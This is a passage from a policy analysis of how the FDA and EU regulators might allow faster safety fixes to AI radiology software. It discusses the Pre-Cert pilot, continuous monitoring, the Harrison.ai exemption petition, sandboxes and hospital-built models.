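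The idea had wide support, but the pilot ended with the FDA's report of September 2022. The FDA concluded that it could not implement the programme under its existing powers and that Congress would have to change the law, according to MedTech Dive. The agency had tested the idea through the De Novo route, which proved a poor way to test it. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* adds that the company appraisals also needed further development. RAPS quotes a critic who had warned early on that the FDA lacked the legal authority and felt vindicated by the outcome.

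The pilot's failure therefore leaves open the main question of whether a good company reliably makes good software. The FDA wrote in the 2026 letter that a previous clearance does not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes needed for future devices. RSNA argued that judging by track record confuses engineering ability with clinical validity, since a company that makes good mammography software may make poor software for finding lung nodules.

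These arguments are weaker when the company is repairing a device it already sells. The intended use, the patients and the reference standard stay the same, and the company's earlier updates to that device are direct evidence of how well it makes them. A certificate could then help decide which manufacturers may release fixes without waiting. On the figures above, a manufacturer whose fixes are bad 10% of the time should release them immediately, and one whose fixes are bad 40% of the time should wait. But few manufacturers have updated any one device often enough for the FDA to tell these two kinds of manufacturer apart.

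### Approvals that expire, and continuous monitoring of risk

Approvals could also expire, so that manufacturers would have to show periodically that their devices still worked. The RealClearHealth opinion piece *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues for this by comparing the devices to doctors, whom licensing bodies and hospitals reassess throughout their careers. It also calls for a better balance between review before sale and monitoring afterwards, and notes that Senate appropriators have asked the FDA to assess whether it has the legal tools to regulate clinical AI.

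*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) calls the regulator's choice between authorising one version of a model and allowing it to adapt the "update problem", but argues that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks. These include covariate shift (a change in the incoming data), concept drift (a change in how the data relate to the correct answer) and instability (a tiny difference in the input producing a very different output). The paper therefore recommends that regulators ask whether a system is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly, and that they focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes.

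*Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk in AI*, published by INSEAD, where two of the researchers worked, mentions that AI systems might eventually monitor one another. For the X-ray software, a second model could flag images for which the two models give different results and send them to a radiologist. This would produce confirmed cases faster than waiting for hospital reports. But if both models had been trained on similar images, they could miss the same cases.

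Babic and colleagues wrote before Congress gave the FDA express authority over change control plans, and the agency has since built its policy on the planning they considered less important. Their argument is persuasive for drift and surprises, because no plan can list them all. It is less persuasive for a retrained model, because testing it before release only makes patients wait, while monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it.

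A short time limit on an early release would be more useful than a time limit alone, like the EU's five-year limit on certificates, which does not speed up a repair. The FDA could let the manufacturer release a safety fix for two months and extend the permission only if confirmed cases showed that it worked. A bad fix could then cause at most 400 extra missed cases, and releasing first would be better if the chance of a bad fix was below 63%. The manufacturer would need confirmed results for about one case in 20 on the older units. Without them, hospitals would have to return to a version known to be defective, even if the fix was good.

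### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company with nine FDA clearances for software that reads chest X-rays and brain CT scans, asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt four types of radiology AI from some 510(k) reviews. The exemption would have covered software that diagnoses suspicious lesions, analyses images, prioritises urgent cases, or combines detection with diagnosis. A manufacturer that already had a 510(k) clearance for such a device could have added new capabilities without getting another. In return, it would have monitored its products after sale, disclosed more about them and trained their users.

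Harrison.ai, which had an obvious commercial interest in the exemption, argued that the US was falling behind. Its software can look for more than 100 findings on an X-ray, but the company estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US.

Most comments opposed the exemption petition. RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones, with no independent check at any stage. AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition* reports that the American College of Radiology listed conditions in case the FDA went ahead, including a narrower range of eligible companies and devices, qualified users, and continuing participation in outside registries. The FDA refused partly because manufacturers would have decided for themselves which monitoring suited the risk, and the petition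 gave the agency no way to evaluate their plans.

The FDA suggested change control plans instead. Harrison.ai replied that these do not solve its problem, which is the evidence the agency requires for software that looks for many findings at once. The company would prefer the FDA to accept tests of the software alone, rather than studies in which many radiologists read the same cases with and without it, and to give more weight to data from other countries.

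The petition was a poor way to speed up safety fixes because it focused on new capabilities. The main argument for releasing an update before review doesn't apply to these, since they don't repair a known defect that could harm patients during the wait. Patients may lose a benefit while they wait, but the FDA can't know how large it is before seeing the evidence. The proposal on evidence could do more to speed up repairs. The maker of the X-ray software could test a retrained model on stored images in weeks. A study with many radiologists would take longer and would reveal little about whether the new model had lost sensitivity on older units.

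### Regulatory sandboxes

The US government's AI plan called for the FDA to help create regulatory sandboxes (supervised tests with some rules relaxed) or AI "Centers of Excellence" whose users would share their data and results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. States have moved faster than federal regulators, but they can't waive the FDA's requirement to clear a significantly changed device. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Hughes (2026) in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that the biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work. On that view, sandboxes are valuable for the evidence they produce.

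Freyer and colleagues note that the new definition of clinical data in the proposed EU reform excludes evidence generated in the reform's regulatory sandboxes, so a manufacturer might complete a supervised trial and be unable to use the results for certification. It is also unclear how these sandboxes would fit with the separate ones under the AI Act.

A sandbox takes too long to arrange for a single urgent repair, because the company and the regulator must first agree on a plan. It would be better suited to testing a release-first rule. A regulator could let a few manufacturers release narrow repairs as soon as they file them, review each one afterwards as usual, and record how many were bad and how long hospitals took to find out. The comparison depends on these two figures, and a year or two of supervised releases could give a first estimate of both.

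### Models built in academic hospitals

In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026, Scott Gottlieb proposed separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported his plan. Such rules might clear up some confusion for hospitals. UC San Diego's health system complains in the university's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the FDA's non-binding guidance leaves hospitals unsure which tools are devices. Hospital researchers can therefore face more scrutiny than vendors of electronic health records, even when both groups' models do the same thing.

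Gottlieb has argued for lighter regulation before, urging the FDA in 2025 to exempt more decision-support software from review. MedTech Dive noted that he was a partner in a venture capital firm and sat on the boards of two health companies, Illumina and Tempus AI. A company that supplies software to hospitals could gain from his plan, though his interests don't make it wrong.

A hospital that repairs its own model has some advantages. It knows which scanners it uses, it can follow its patients to a confirmed diagnosis, and a mistake affects only its own patients. But it sees far fewer cases than a manufacturer. A large centre with 50 cases of collapsed lung a month would need nearly ten months to detect a four-point fall in sensitivity, even if it confirmed every case.

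Any such exemption also needs firm limits. Freyer and colleagues find the proposed European limits on hospital-built devices easy to get round. Hospitals could pass a device to one another for the sake of patients' health, but every medical device serves that purpose. A developer could also satisfy the rule that no equivalent product may be on sale by adding or altering a feature. They recommend real control by the hospital and oversight in proportion to risk. It would be safer to exempt only repairs that the hospital's own staff have made and tested, and to end the exemption when the model leaves the hospital.

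### The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027

The FDA published its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 on October 1, 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the list includes final guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices, which the agency issued in draft in January 2025, and draft advice on generative AI. The agency accepted comments on the list until November 30.

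Neither document can remove the legal requirement to file a new 510(k) for a significant change, because guidance does not alter regulations. But the FDA can use guidance to explain when it will allow a repair to be released before clearance, as it did for recalls in its 1995 memorandum. Updating that memorandum for AI would be the quickest of these reforms. The FDA could add a deadline for the assessment before release and specify how many confirmed cases a threshold change or a retrained model needs.
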